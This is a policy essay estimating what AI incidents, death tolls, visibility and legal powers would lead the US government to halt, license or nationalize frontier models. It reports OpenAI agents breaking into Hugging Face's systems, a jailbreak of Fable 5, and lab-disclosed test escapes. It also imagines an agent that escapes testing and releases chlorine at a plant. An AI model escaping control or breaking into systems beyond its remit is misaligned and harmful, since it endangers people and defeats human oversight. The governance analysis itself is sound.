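The government stopped Fable 5 but left OpenAI to restrain itself, even though the attack on Hugging Face was by most measures the more serious event. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, while the jailbreak of Fable 5 had only shown that somebody might misuse it.

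Part of the reason is that the export power suited one case much better than the other. Fable 5 had users worldwide, so cutting off foreigners shut it down. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal one with no customers. Commerce could perhaps have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working on it, which would have disrupted the research without necessarily stopping it. The FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use, but it had not become law.

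Lutnick also had only one company to deal with in June, and he could undo the order with a second letter. By September several developers had reported break-ins, and Congress was discussing permanent rules for the whole industry. Such rules give every developer a reason to lobby, and mistakes in them are much harder to correct.

OpenAI's own pauses probably also made an order seem less necessary. They can't be the whole explanation, since Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests after the company had already stopped them. But Ducey acted after a death and a widely seen video, and there were no comparable images in OpenAI's case.

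The president could accept the June order as protection against hostile foreigners without changing his mind about AI, and an official told Axios that the president did not want to hurt the industry. A law passed in response to the Hugging Face incident would have needed his signature, and signing it would have meant admitting that AI systems might escape their developers' control. Officials may therefore act on a smaller incident when they can describe it as a foreign threat than when it involves only an American company and its own models.

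### Danger or quarrel?

If the June order was mainly a way to punish Anthropic, it is poor evidence about how governments respond to danger. There are good reasons to suspect that it was. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Anthropic also tested eight other models, including its small and much less capable Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one exploit in Amazon's report. The company has an interest in that result, but most of those models were on sale, so outsiders could check it.

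There are also reasons to think that officials were genuinely worried. The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little to gain from a shutdown. The administration first asked Anthropic to act on its own. It later restricted GPT-5.6 on similar grounds, although OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Fable 5 went offline, which makes it less likely that the restriction was an attempt to look even-handed. The controls ended after 18 days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a government that mainly wanted to hurt it could have done far more damage by waiting longer to lift them.

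The worry was probably real, and the quarrel probably affected the form of the restriction. OpenAI agreed to a limited release and kept some of its customers, whereas Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and lost all of its customers for at least two weeks. A company with better relations in Washington might well have received a phone call about the same report instead of an order. The Fable 5 order therefore counts as a response to danger, but it also required an official with the power to act and a company that would not cooperate. It gives little reason to expect a longer or broader halt, which this administration did not attempt even after the attack on Hugging Face.

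## How visibility and clear attribution change the number of deaths needed

The attack on Hugging Face had an undisputed cause, but it killed nobody and left nothing to film. The Tumbler Ridge shooting horrified Canada, but nobody could show that ChatGPT had made it more likely. Neither led to a halt. A clearer cause or more attention should reduce the number of deaths needed to cause one, and there is a fairly good measurement of attention's effect.

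### What news coverage is worth in deaths

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, and American television news covered the shooting but not the storm. The storm's victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

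In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), the economists Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether news coverage itself influenced US relief decisions. They collected data on 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They checked whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN had mentioned each disaster and whether the US government's disaster office had sent relief. The networks covered about one in ten of these disasters, and the office sent relief to about one in five of them.

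Worse disasters get more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of coverage on relief. The economists therefore used two things that affect coverage without changing how bad a disaster is: the dates of the Olympic Games, and the number of minutes that each day's broadcasts spent on their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The Olympics don't change how much damage an earthquake does, so if relief falls during the Games, the likely reason is that the earthquake got less coverage. Disasters during the Games were about five percentage points less likely to appear on the news, and the chance of relief fell by about as much. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster in the busiest period for news needed about six times as many deaths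 as one in the quietest.

One objection is that big stories distract officials as well as journalists. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the busiest third of each year for news, reasoning that officials do not become more generous just because there is little news on television. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same, but it became much less precise.

They also calculated how many deaths each type of disaster needs to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person:

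| Type of disaster | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|
| Volcano | 1 |
| Earthquake | 2 |
| Fire | 12 |
| Storm | 280 |
| Flood | 674 |
| Landslide | 882 |
| Epidemic | 1,696 |
| Drought | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38,920 |

The largest ratios are very uncertain. The sample has only 38 food shortages, and if that estimate is off by one standard error, the ratio changes about fivefold. The paper's introduction attaches the largest figure to droughts, but the table gives it for food shortages. The order is more believable than the numbers, with sudden, filmable disasters at the top and slow ones that kill people in scattered places at the bottom. A disaster in Africa also needed about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe.

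These ratios concern news coverage, which is only one of the factors that determine relief. In the regressions that control for deaths, news coverage is associated with about the same increase in the chance of relief as 25 to 30 times as many deaths. This is probably an upper limit on the effect of coverage for the average disaster, because journalists also notice kinds of suffering that the data leave out. If AI incidents are at all similar, visibility could change the number of deaths needed by a factor of about ten, but is very unlikely to change it by a factor of thousands.

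News coverage may not affect AI policy the way it affected disaster relief. An ambassador could release the first $25,000 of relief without asking Congress, and no industry lobbied against it. The data also end in 2002, before social media. But coverage probably still matters most for borderline events. It raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points for disasters that would reach the news only in a quiet period, but made little difference for something like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which was certain to get help. An AI disaster with 100,000 deaths would lead the news whatever else was happening, so visibility should matter most for events that kill tens or hundreds.

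Networks usually ran their first story within days of a disaster, and 85% of the disasters they covered appeared on only one day. If investigators take six months to find that an AI system was involved, most people will have stopped following the story by then. But the study found no sign that audiences tire of disasters. Networks were about seven percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered another of the same type, on a different continent, in the previous three days. Two AI accidents in a week might therefore each get more attention than either would alone.

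### Dread, unfamiliarity and the number killed

By the same measure of top stories, the busiest news day of 1979 came during the accident at Three Mile Island, although nobody had died. It was busier than any day of the Iran hostage crisis that year. Chernobyl, which happened abroad and far from American cameras, did not produce either of the two busiest news days of 1986.

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gives the best-known explanation of why some accidents matter much more than their death tolls suggest. It summarizes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings fell into two main groups, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard,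 the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic thought that people treat an accident as a signal about what might happen next. A train crash can kill many people without causing much alarm beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory leads people to expect worse ones. An AI agent that killed people by itself would probably alarm the public in the way a reactor accident does. People would treat a shooting planned with a chatbot more like a train crash, at least in the United States, where shootings are familiar.

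However, a disaster does not shift every perception of risk in the same direction. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared small surveys from just before and just after the explosion. Dread of nuclear power rose, but people also felt they knew more about the risk and rated its severity lower.

Other research finds that concern rises much more slowly than the number killed. In 1984 Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff examined risk analysts' proposed formula, which makes the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people proportional to *N*^α. If α is above 1, one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. They argued that no function of *N* alone could adequately guide policy, because it ignores what an accident signals about future risk. In a 1997 experiment, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues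 asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents seem to have given more weight to the share of people saved than to the number.

The relief data show a similar pattern. Eisensee and Strömberg found that each tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of relief by about ten percentage points, so going from 10 deaths to 100 mattered about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If AI policy works this way, the difference between the popular guesses of 100,000 and a million deaths matters less than it seems to.

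### Four questions about the cause

People may mean several things when they say an AI system "caused" a disaster, and a government can know that some of them are true without knowing whether the others are.

| Question | Outcome that most needs an answer |
|---|---|
| Did an AI system take part? | Any measure aimed at AI |
| Would the harm have happened without it? | Damages in court; a law that has strong opponents |
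| Which model was it, and who developed it? | A halt on one model |
| Do other models have the same fault? | A halt on a class of models; licensing |

An official can stop a single model without deciding whether that model made a difference. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. The Commerce Department still stopped Fable 5, though it had to know which model to name in its letter.

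To justify stopping a whole class of models, officials need some reason to think that other models share the fault, much as the second 737 MAX crash made it harder to blame one airline. A company can help supply that reason if it argues that stopping only its model is unfair because every other model can do the same thing, since that is also an argument for stopping them all.

Licensing requires a less specific explanation of what caused the deaths. In 1938 legislators required safety tests for all new drugs because they saw that existing law would let any company make the same kind of mistake, even though they did not believe that other medicines contained antifreeze. For nationalization, the cause of the deaths matters mainly if a court makes the developer pay damages that ruin it.

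Whether the harm would have happened anyway is often the hardest question. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried it on ten incidents. The first step is to decide whether AI was a causal factor. For psychological harm from chatbots, they found that nobody could tell whether the harm would have happened without a given conversation. The incident qualified only after they assessed conversations with a shared cause as a group.

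One suggestion is to treat harm that is hard to trace in individual cases as banks treat fraud, by setting a normal rate and investigating when it changes. If suicides among users rose soon after a company released a new model and fell when it withdrew the model, investigators could link the rise to the model without establishing which deaths it had caused. Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer in much the same way. However, the company holds most of the data needed to detect the change.

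### COVID-19, a disaster with a disputed cause

COVID-19 has been as visible as any event since the Second World War. Countries have reported over seven million deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. But investigators still disagree about whether the virus came from infected animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not shared many early patients' genetic sequences or enough information about safety at the laboratories. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

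After millions of deaths, people still dispute whether a laboratory was involved at all. A higher death toll brings more investigators, but they cannot examine records that somebody has withheld or destroyed.

Controls on risky pathogen research show how much the dispute over COVID-19's origin mattered. In October 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Government laboratories had recently admitted mishaps with anthrax and bird flu, though nobody had died in them. The pause lasted until December 2017. After COVID-19 emerged, more than five years passed before a president ordered anything similar. The Biden administration issued stricter review rules in 2024, and on May 5, 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump signed an order to replace them. His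 order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern" and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

The policy, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research with any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects can still receive funding after a review that includes an independent body. Researchers or institutions that break the rules could lose eligibility for funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an approving essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, notes that purely computational design remains allowed unless a foreign "entity of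 concern" is involved. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that other scientists are less happy, and that even some who favor tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support.

The policy falls short of a halt because a private laboratory that takes no federal money can still do the experiments. But it is a serious restriction, and it was imposed without clear attribution. Trump had blamed the Wuhan laboratory since 2020, and a president has a great deal of control over research grants, so he did not have to convince the virologists who disagreed with him. Even so, he issued no such order in his first term.

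In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. By June 2002 Congress had required laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, and people with access to them to pass a security check, which was close to licensing. The FBI did not publicly identify a suspect as the attacker until 2008, after he had killed himself. Legislators did not need to know who had mailed the letters, because nobody doubted that the attack was deliberate and they could see that laboratories held such pathogens with too little oversight. The September 11 attacks had also made Congress unusually willing to pass security laws, so five deaths might not have been enough at another time.

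### Three AI events with 60 deaths each

Suppose three events each kill 60 Americans, just above the threshold of 50 in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. In the first, an AI agent escapes from a test, takes over the controls of a chemical plant and releases chlorine. In the second, a gunman commits a massacre that he planned with a chatbot's help. In the third, someone releases an engineered disease that they may have designed with an open model.

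**The agent.** The developer's logs of the agent's commands would be excellent evidence if they survived, and the plant's own records might confirm them. Investigators might identify the model within days, though OpenAI took about a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. The main weakness is that the developer would control the logs and could limit what outside investigators see, as OpenAI did after that attack. Good plant records would make it much harder for the developer to deny or minimize what happened.

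The deaths must also be easy to connect to the attack. If the agent had disabled hospital computers instead, doctors might disagree about which patients would have lived. In 2020 German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to another city because of a cyberattack on a hospital. They could not prove that the delay had killed her.

After a shooting by someone who had used a chatbot, everyone would know about the deaths within hours, but the chatbot's role would come out later. The allegation that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter appeared about seven months after the attack. Police might find the conversations on the gunman's phone. If he had deleted them, investigators would depend on the company, which could release the messages in which its chatbot urged him to get help and resist releasing the rest.

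If a gunman used a chatbot to plan a mass shooting, investigators could easily identify the model, but they would find it very hard to show that it made a difference. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people without a chatbot's help. The main federal response was a ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire faster, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024. A president who did not want to restrict AI could fairly point out that the country already had such massacres without it.

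If someone used AI to engineer and release a germ, doctors might not realize at first that the outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed restaurant workers, and the truth came out only about a year later, when the group's leader accused some of his followers. Genetic analysis is much better now and might quickly show that someone had engineered the germ, but it would not identify the software they had used.

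If the designer had used a company's chatbot, the company might have a record of the conversations. With an open model, the only records might be on the designer's own computer, and the model's developer could truthfully say it did not know whether the model had been used. A stolen model would pose a similar problem. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only when the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, which the developer usually cannot see.

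Naming the open model would not help much, since a halt could not recall the copies. But officials could test other open models for the same fault by making the same kind of request. A disease that might still be spreading would cause far more dread than a shooting that had ended. The disease is therefore the least likely of the three cases to stop a particular model, but it could lead to rules for open models in general, as the anthrax letters did for laboratories.

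### A scale for rating events

The following scale rates visibility in the country whose government would have to act, and attribution by what informed opponents accept.

| Rating | Visibility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Leads the national news for a day at most, often because the deaths are scattered or abroad | Informed people dispute whether AI took part, or nobody knows which model it was |
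| Medium | Leads the news for several days, with named victims or a clear location | People accept that a known model took part but dispute whether the harm would have happened without it |
| High | Leads the news for two weeks or more, with striking pictures or fear of a repeat | Within a month, even the developer accepts which model it was and that the harm would not have happened without it |

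The ratings below are rough judgements, and an event that falls between two descriptions gets the lower rating. A separate column records whether other models seem to share the fault, because a halt on one model does not depend on whether they do.

| Event | Visibility | Attribution | Same fault in other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Medium | High | Yes, judging by similar incidents at other companies |
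| Tumbler Ridge shooting | High in Canada | Medium | Probably |
| Tech Against Terrorism's count of over 70 deaths | Low | Low | Probably, judging by its tests of 27 models |
| Chlorine release by an agent, 60 deaths | High | High if the logs survive | Probably |
| Shooting planned with a chatbot, 60 deaths | High | Medium | Probably |
| Engineered disease, 60 deaths | High | Low | Unknown until someone tests them |

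The cutoffs of a day, two weeks and a month are somewhat arbitrary. It matters more that raters score each event before looking at how the government responded. Otherwise they might rate an event as highly visible because a law followed, and the scale could not then help explain why the law passed. Ratings can also change long after the harm, as they would have for thalidomide.

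## Estimating what a future AI event would need

Comparing the drug, nuclear, aviation, takeover and AI cases gives one estimate of how many deaths it would take to bring about each outcome. A second estimate comes from listing the steps needed to get from an event to a government order and multiplying their probabilities. Both estimates are imprecise, but they have different weaknesses, so it helps to see where they agree.

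### The cases side by side

The table below uses the same low, medium and high ratings as before, for the country whose government had to act. It also adds the ozone hole. Scientists reported in 1985 that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, the chemicals responsible. Nobody could attribute a particular death to the hole, and scientists were still confirming the role of CFCs when governments signed. AI Impacts includes the discovery in its catalogue of warning signs.

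| Case | Deaths | Visibility | Attribution | Existing power | Pending bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 0 | Low | Medium | Yes | Not needed | Halt on two models |
| Cruise | 0 | Medium | High | Yes | Not needed | Halt on one company's driverless cars |
| Uber | 1 | Medium | High | Yes | Not needed | Halt on one company's tests |
| 737 MAX, first crash | 189 | Medium | Medium | Yes, unused | Not needed | No halt |
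| 737 MAX, second crash | 157 | High | High | Yes | Not needed | Halt on one aircraft model |
| Three Mile Island | 0 | High | High | Yes | Not needed | Pause on new reactor licences |
| Ozone hole | None identified | Medium | Medium | No | Treaty talks under way | Phase-out of CFCs |
| Chernobyl, Italy | About 30 early, none confirmed in Italy | High | High | No | No | All plants closed after a referendum |
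| Fukushima, Germany | No early radiation deaths | High | High | Yes | Not needed at first | All plants closed |
| Fukushima, France | No early radiation deaths | High | High | Yes, unused | No | No halt |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 105 | Medium | High | Seizure only | Yes | Limited licensing |
| Thalidomide, United States | About 17 injured babies; thousands of victims abroad | High from July 1962 | High by then | Refusal of unsafe drugs | Yes | Full licensing |
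| Thalidomide, Britain | Hundreds of surviving victims | Medium | High | No | No | Voluntary scheme; licensing about seven years later |
| Anthrax letters | 5 | High | Low | Limited | No | Close to licensing for laboratories |
| Northern Rock | 0 | High | Not applicable | No | No | Nationalization |
| Hatfield rail crash | 4 | High | High | Yes | Not needed | Takeover after insolvency |
| September 11 | Nearly 3,000 | High | Medium for screening | No | No | Takeover of airport screening |
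| Bhopal, American response | At least 2,000, abroad | High | Medium | Partial | Yes | Disclosure rules |
| COVID-19 | Over 7 million reported | High | Low | Over research funds | No | Funding limits after five years |
| Hugging Face attack | 0 | Medium | High | Doubtful | Yes | No halt |
| Tumbler Ridge | 8 | High | Medium | No | Promised | Bill, not yet law |
| Tech Against Terrorism's count | Over 70 | Low | Low | No | No | Testimony |

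Some of these ratings are debatable. The Fable 5 jailbreak gets a low rating for visibility because hardly anyone outside the government and the two companies knew about it before the order, although the shutdown that followed was very visible.

### Deaths alone set no threshold

For each of the four outcomes, the least deadly event that brought it about killed fewer people than the deadliest event that did not. No death toll therefore separates the events that brought about an outcome from those that did not.

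| Outcome | Least deadly event that sufficed | Deadliest event that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on one model or product | Fable 5 jailbreak, 0 | First 737 MAX crash, 189 |
| Halt on a whole class | Three Mile Island, 0 | COVID-19, over 7 million; with an agreed source, Bhopal, at least 2,000 |
| Licensing | Anthrax letters, 5 | COVID-19, over 7 million; with an agreed source, Bhopal, at least 2,000 |
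| Nationalization | Northern Rock, 0; after an accident, Hatfield, 4 | Bhopal, at least 2,000 |

Past disasters do not give a threshold for how much harm brings a halt, licensing or nationalization, even if we leave out two unusual cases: COVID-19, whose origin is disputed, and Bhopal, which killed people abroad. Thalidomide injured far more babies in Britain than in the United States, yet Britain took years longer to pass a licensing law. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 killed 270 people, but private companies continued to run airport screening.

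Deaths still matter. Regulators might not have grounded the 737 MAX if nobody had died in the second crash. But a forecast that uses only the death toll will often be wrong, because the other columns vary so much between cases.

### What officials already had to work with

The pattern is clearer when the cases are sorted by whether officials already had the legal power to order a halt. Officials used such a power in six cases: Fable 5, Cruise, Uber, the second 737 MAX crash, Three Mile Island and Germany after Fukushima. In five of the six, the technology had directly killed at most one person when the order came. Officials do not always use the power, and they did not in France or after the first 737 MAX crash, but where it exists, very few deaths may be enough to bring a halt.

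Where officials already had a pending bill, licensing followed about a hundred deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and thalidomide injuries that were mostly abroad. A bill was also pending at the time of Bhopal, but it dealt with toxic waste and led to disclosure rules. A pending bill seems to make a law pass sooner without making it stricter than its sponsors had planned, although the new-drug clause of 1938 is an exception.

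When officials had neither, the time they took to act varied most. Britain took about seven years to license medicines after thalidomide. Congress took over airport screening in ten weeks, and Parliament nationalized Northern Rock in three days once ministers had given up on a private sale. The fast laws followed a foreign attack or a threat to people's savings, and no accident in the table led to a law that quickly from scratch.

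American officials are better prepared to stop a single model than to bring about some other outcomes. They can rely on the export power that the Commerce Department used in June 2026, though its legal basis is weak. Congress also has several proposals for a clearer power, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

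The bipartisan bill closest to licensing is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The drug law of 1938 had a similar deadline.

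Less legislation has been drafted to halt a class of models. The main text is the Sanders–Casar ban. Crowell & Moring also mention news reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, until the government has set up safeguards. As for nationalization, no bill would let an official run a developer's models, although Sanders's stock tax might come close.

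### Ranges for the four outcomes

Each range below starts at the death toll where the cases make an outcome plausible and ends where its absence would be surprising. The ranges apply to a highly visible event with an accepted cause and deaths mostly in the United States, under American law as it stood in December 2026.

| Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Halt on one model for weeks or longer | 0 to about 350 |
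| Licensing of frontier models | About 100 to 3,000 |
| Halt on a class of frontier models for months or longer | About 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Nationalization of a developer | No range for accidental deaths; 0 if the developer fails financially or the military needs it |

The lower figure for halting one model comes from Fable 5, and the upper one comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, which the American regulator grounded after two crashes killed 346 people. An AI company with good lawyers and friends in government might delay a halt for about as long as Boeing delayed the grounding.

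**Licensing.** The lower figure, 100 deaths, is roughly the elixir's toll. It may be too low, because the same share of today's much larger American population would be about 280 people. The anthrax letters killed only five, but they came so soon after September 11 that they are a poor guide to what an accident would do. The upper figure is the toll of September 11, after which the Senate voted unanimously to take over airport screening, arguably a larger step than licensing. A review with a deadline, as in Gottheimer's bill, belongs near the bottom of the range, and a system that lets the government withhold approval indefinitely belongs nearer the top.

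**A class of models.** This range is the most speculative. Some countries shut down whole classes of reactors after few or no deaths, but they could manage without those reactors or their regulators already had the power to stop them. September 11 is a better guide to stopping something that the economy depends on. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded all civilian flights about an hour after the first crash and began letting airliners fly again two days later. A few thousand deaths might therefore stop frontier models for days, but a halt lasting months would probably require more deaths.

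The upper figure reflects how slowly concern rises with the number killed. An event with 100,000 deaths and an accepted cause would already have everyone's attention. If officials still refused to act, more deaths probably would not change their minds. The figure matches the popular guess only by coincidence.

**Nationalization.** Accidental deaths never led to a government takeover in these cases unless financial failure or military value was also a factor, so we can't use the cases to estimate a range for the number of deaths required.

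The ranges need adjusting for less visible events, because the relief data suggest that low visibility could raise the number of deaths needed by a factor of about ten. A similar multiplier would not help when the cause of an event is unclear, since even millions of deaths from COVID-19 did not lead to agreement on its origin.

### Multiplying the chances

The second method takes an event as given and estimates the chances of four things:

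1. Informed people accept the cause firmly enough to justify the outcome.
2. Attention lasts until officials can decide.
3. An instrument is ready, either an existing power or a bill that could pass soon.
4. No blocking actor stops the measure, and the official who has to act does so.

The chance of the outcome is the product of the four inputs. Even a terrible event can fail to draw attention. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already have some idea of what it would mean. If so, the way experts describe AI risks before a disaster affects the second input as well as the first.

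Suppose an AI agent runs a cyberattack that kills 60 Americans, and the outcome in question is a halt on the model within a year. Say the chance that people accept the cause is 0.8, because the agent's commands leave records. The chance that attention lasts is 0.7. The chance that an instrument is ready is 0.5, because the export power may not fit and Congress has passed none of its bills. The chance that nobody blocks the halt is 0.4, because the president dislikes restricting AI companies. Then:

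0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.112, or about 11%.

Now suppose that Congress had passed a suspension power before the attack. An instrument would almost certainly be ready, so the third input rises to 0.95. The fourth rises to 0.7, because a halt would need one willing Secretary and a president who does not interfere, instead of a majority in both chambers and a signature:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.372, or about 37%.

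The attack is the same in both calculations, but a halt is more than three times as likely in the second. On these guesses, having the power ready raises the chance of a halt roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in deaths would. With 6,000 deaths and no new power, attention might rise to 0.95 and the fourth input to 0.7, which gives about 27%. If the shock also let Congress pass a law within weeks, the third input might rise to 0.8 and the result to about 43%.

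All of these inputs are illustrative judgements, not measurements. Lowering or raising each one by 0.1 in the first calculation gives results from 5% to 22%. Forecasters' answers to conditional questions would be a better source. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes a workshop that used such questions, asking for example how likely limits on computing power would be with and without a warning shot.

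Each probability in the product must also assume that the earlier conditions hold. For example, attention might have a 0.7 chance of lasting if people accept the cause, but only a 0.4 chance if they still dispute it. If the chance that they accept it is 0.8, the overall chance of lasting attention is 0.64. The product should use 0.7 rather than 0.64, because it covers only the cases in which people have accepted the cause.

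Even after the same attack, different outcomes need different inputs. Licensing would take months, so the chance that attention lasts might be 0.5, and a veto would be much more likely. Multiplying inputs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 gives a 4% chance of licensing. For a halt on a whole class of models, people would also have to accept that other models share the fault. Inputs of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 give a 1% chance of such a halt.

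The lowest input matters most, because raising it to certainty (1.0) would increase the result more than doing the same for any other input. In the first calculation, the lowest input is the one for the blocking actor, at 0.4, and raising it to 1.0 would multiply the result by 2.5.

### Four possible events

The next table gives the estimated chance that each of four events would lead the US government to halt at least one model within a year.

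| Event | Cause accepted | Attention lasts | Instrument ready | Nobody blocks | Chance today | Each input 0.1 lower or higher | Chance with a suspension power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another test escape, no deaths | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2% | Under 1% to 6% | 14% |
| Chatbot-assisted attack, 20 deaths | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2% | Under 1% to 6% | 5% |
| Cyberattack by an AI agent, 60 deaths | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11% | 5% to 22% | 37% |
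| Disease of disputed origin, 10,000 deaths | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2% | 0 to 6% | 4% |

The last column changes only the third and fourth inputs. They become 0.8 and 0.5 for the test escape, 0.6 and 0.6 for the chatbot-assisted attack, 0.95 and 0.7 for the cyberattack, and 0.6 and 0.7 for the disease.

**Another test escape.** Past cases don't settle whether this would lead to a halt. Officials stopped Fable 5 although no one had died, but none of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed later in 2026 led to a halt. The estimate depends most on which legal power officials could use. An export order does little to a model with no customers. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, because it excludes structured testing and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), covers only systems offered to third parties. The FRONTIER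 Act would cover internal use, which is why a suspension power of that kind raises the estimate so much.

The table also assumes that the public hears about the escape, because one that stays secret cannot lead to a halt, licensing or nationalization. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two incidents in May and June 2026, one involving RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the European authorities and has not said whether it reported the second.

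Some people think 2% is far too low because the historical comparison is wrong. *Warning shots* argues that politicians could wait for a disaster before acting in the past because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone. Once they understood this, they would take AI as seriously as a possible war, even before anyone had died. This is possible, and the method can represent it with a higher fourth input. But even if that input were 0.9, the chance of a halt after a test escape would be only about 6%, because officials would still lack a suitable instrument, though very frightened officials might find or invent one.

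**A chatbot-assisted attack.** Twenty deaths are well within the range for a halt on one model, but that range assumes the cause is accepted. Tumbler Ridge, which led only to company promises and a bill, is a closer comparison. The estimate depends most on whether informed people agree that the chatbot made the attack possible or deadlier. If the probability of agreement were 0.8, as in the cyberattack, the estimate would rise from 2% to 9%. A suspension power would raise it less, partly because 20 deaths are below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50. Rules on when companies must call the police are a much more likely response.

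**A cyberattack by an AI agent.** Sixty deaths are near the bottom of the range for one model, which fits an estimate of 11% today and 37% with a suspension power. The blocking actor matters most. Such attacks have already happened, though most have targeted data or money. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss government confirmed its first five cases of attacks using AI agents in November. Four of the attacks succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure.

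The input of 0.8 for the cause may be too high. *AI Hacking Incidents (2026)*, a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. It rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of them, about half, and names a model in only 119. Investigators would work much harder after 60 deaths, but finding the cause would still depend partly on luck. Google learned of what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack because the hackers had left their own server unsecured, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Google*, and it has not linked the attack to a known group.

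An attack may also involve several models. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* describes ARTEX, a hacking tool that can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Copies of the tool kept circulating after its original page came down. If an ARTEX user killed 60 people, each company could blame the others, and stopping one model would achieve little. That would make a halt on a single model less likely and strengthen the case for broader rules.

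Officials might also respond by improving defences. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline for days. Three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration used an existing power to make pipeline operators report cyberattacks. Imposing this rule on potential victims was much easier than restricting the attackers' tools would have been.

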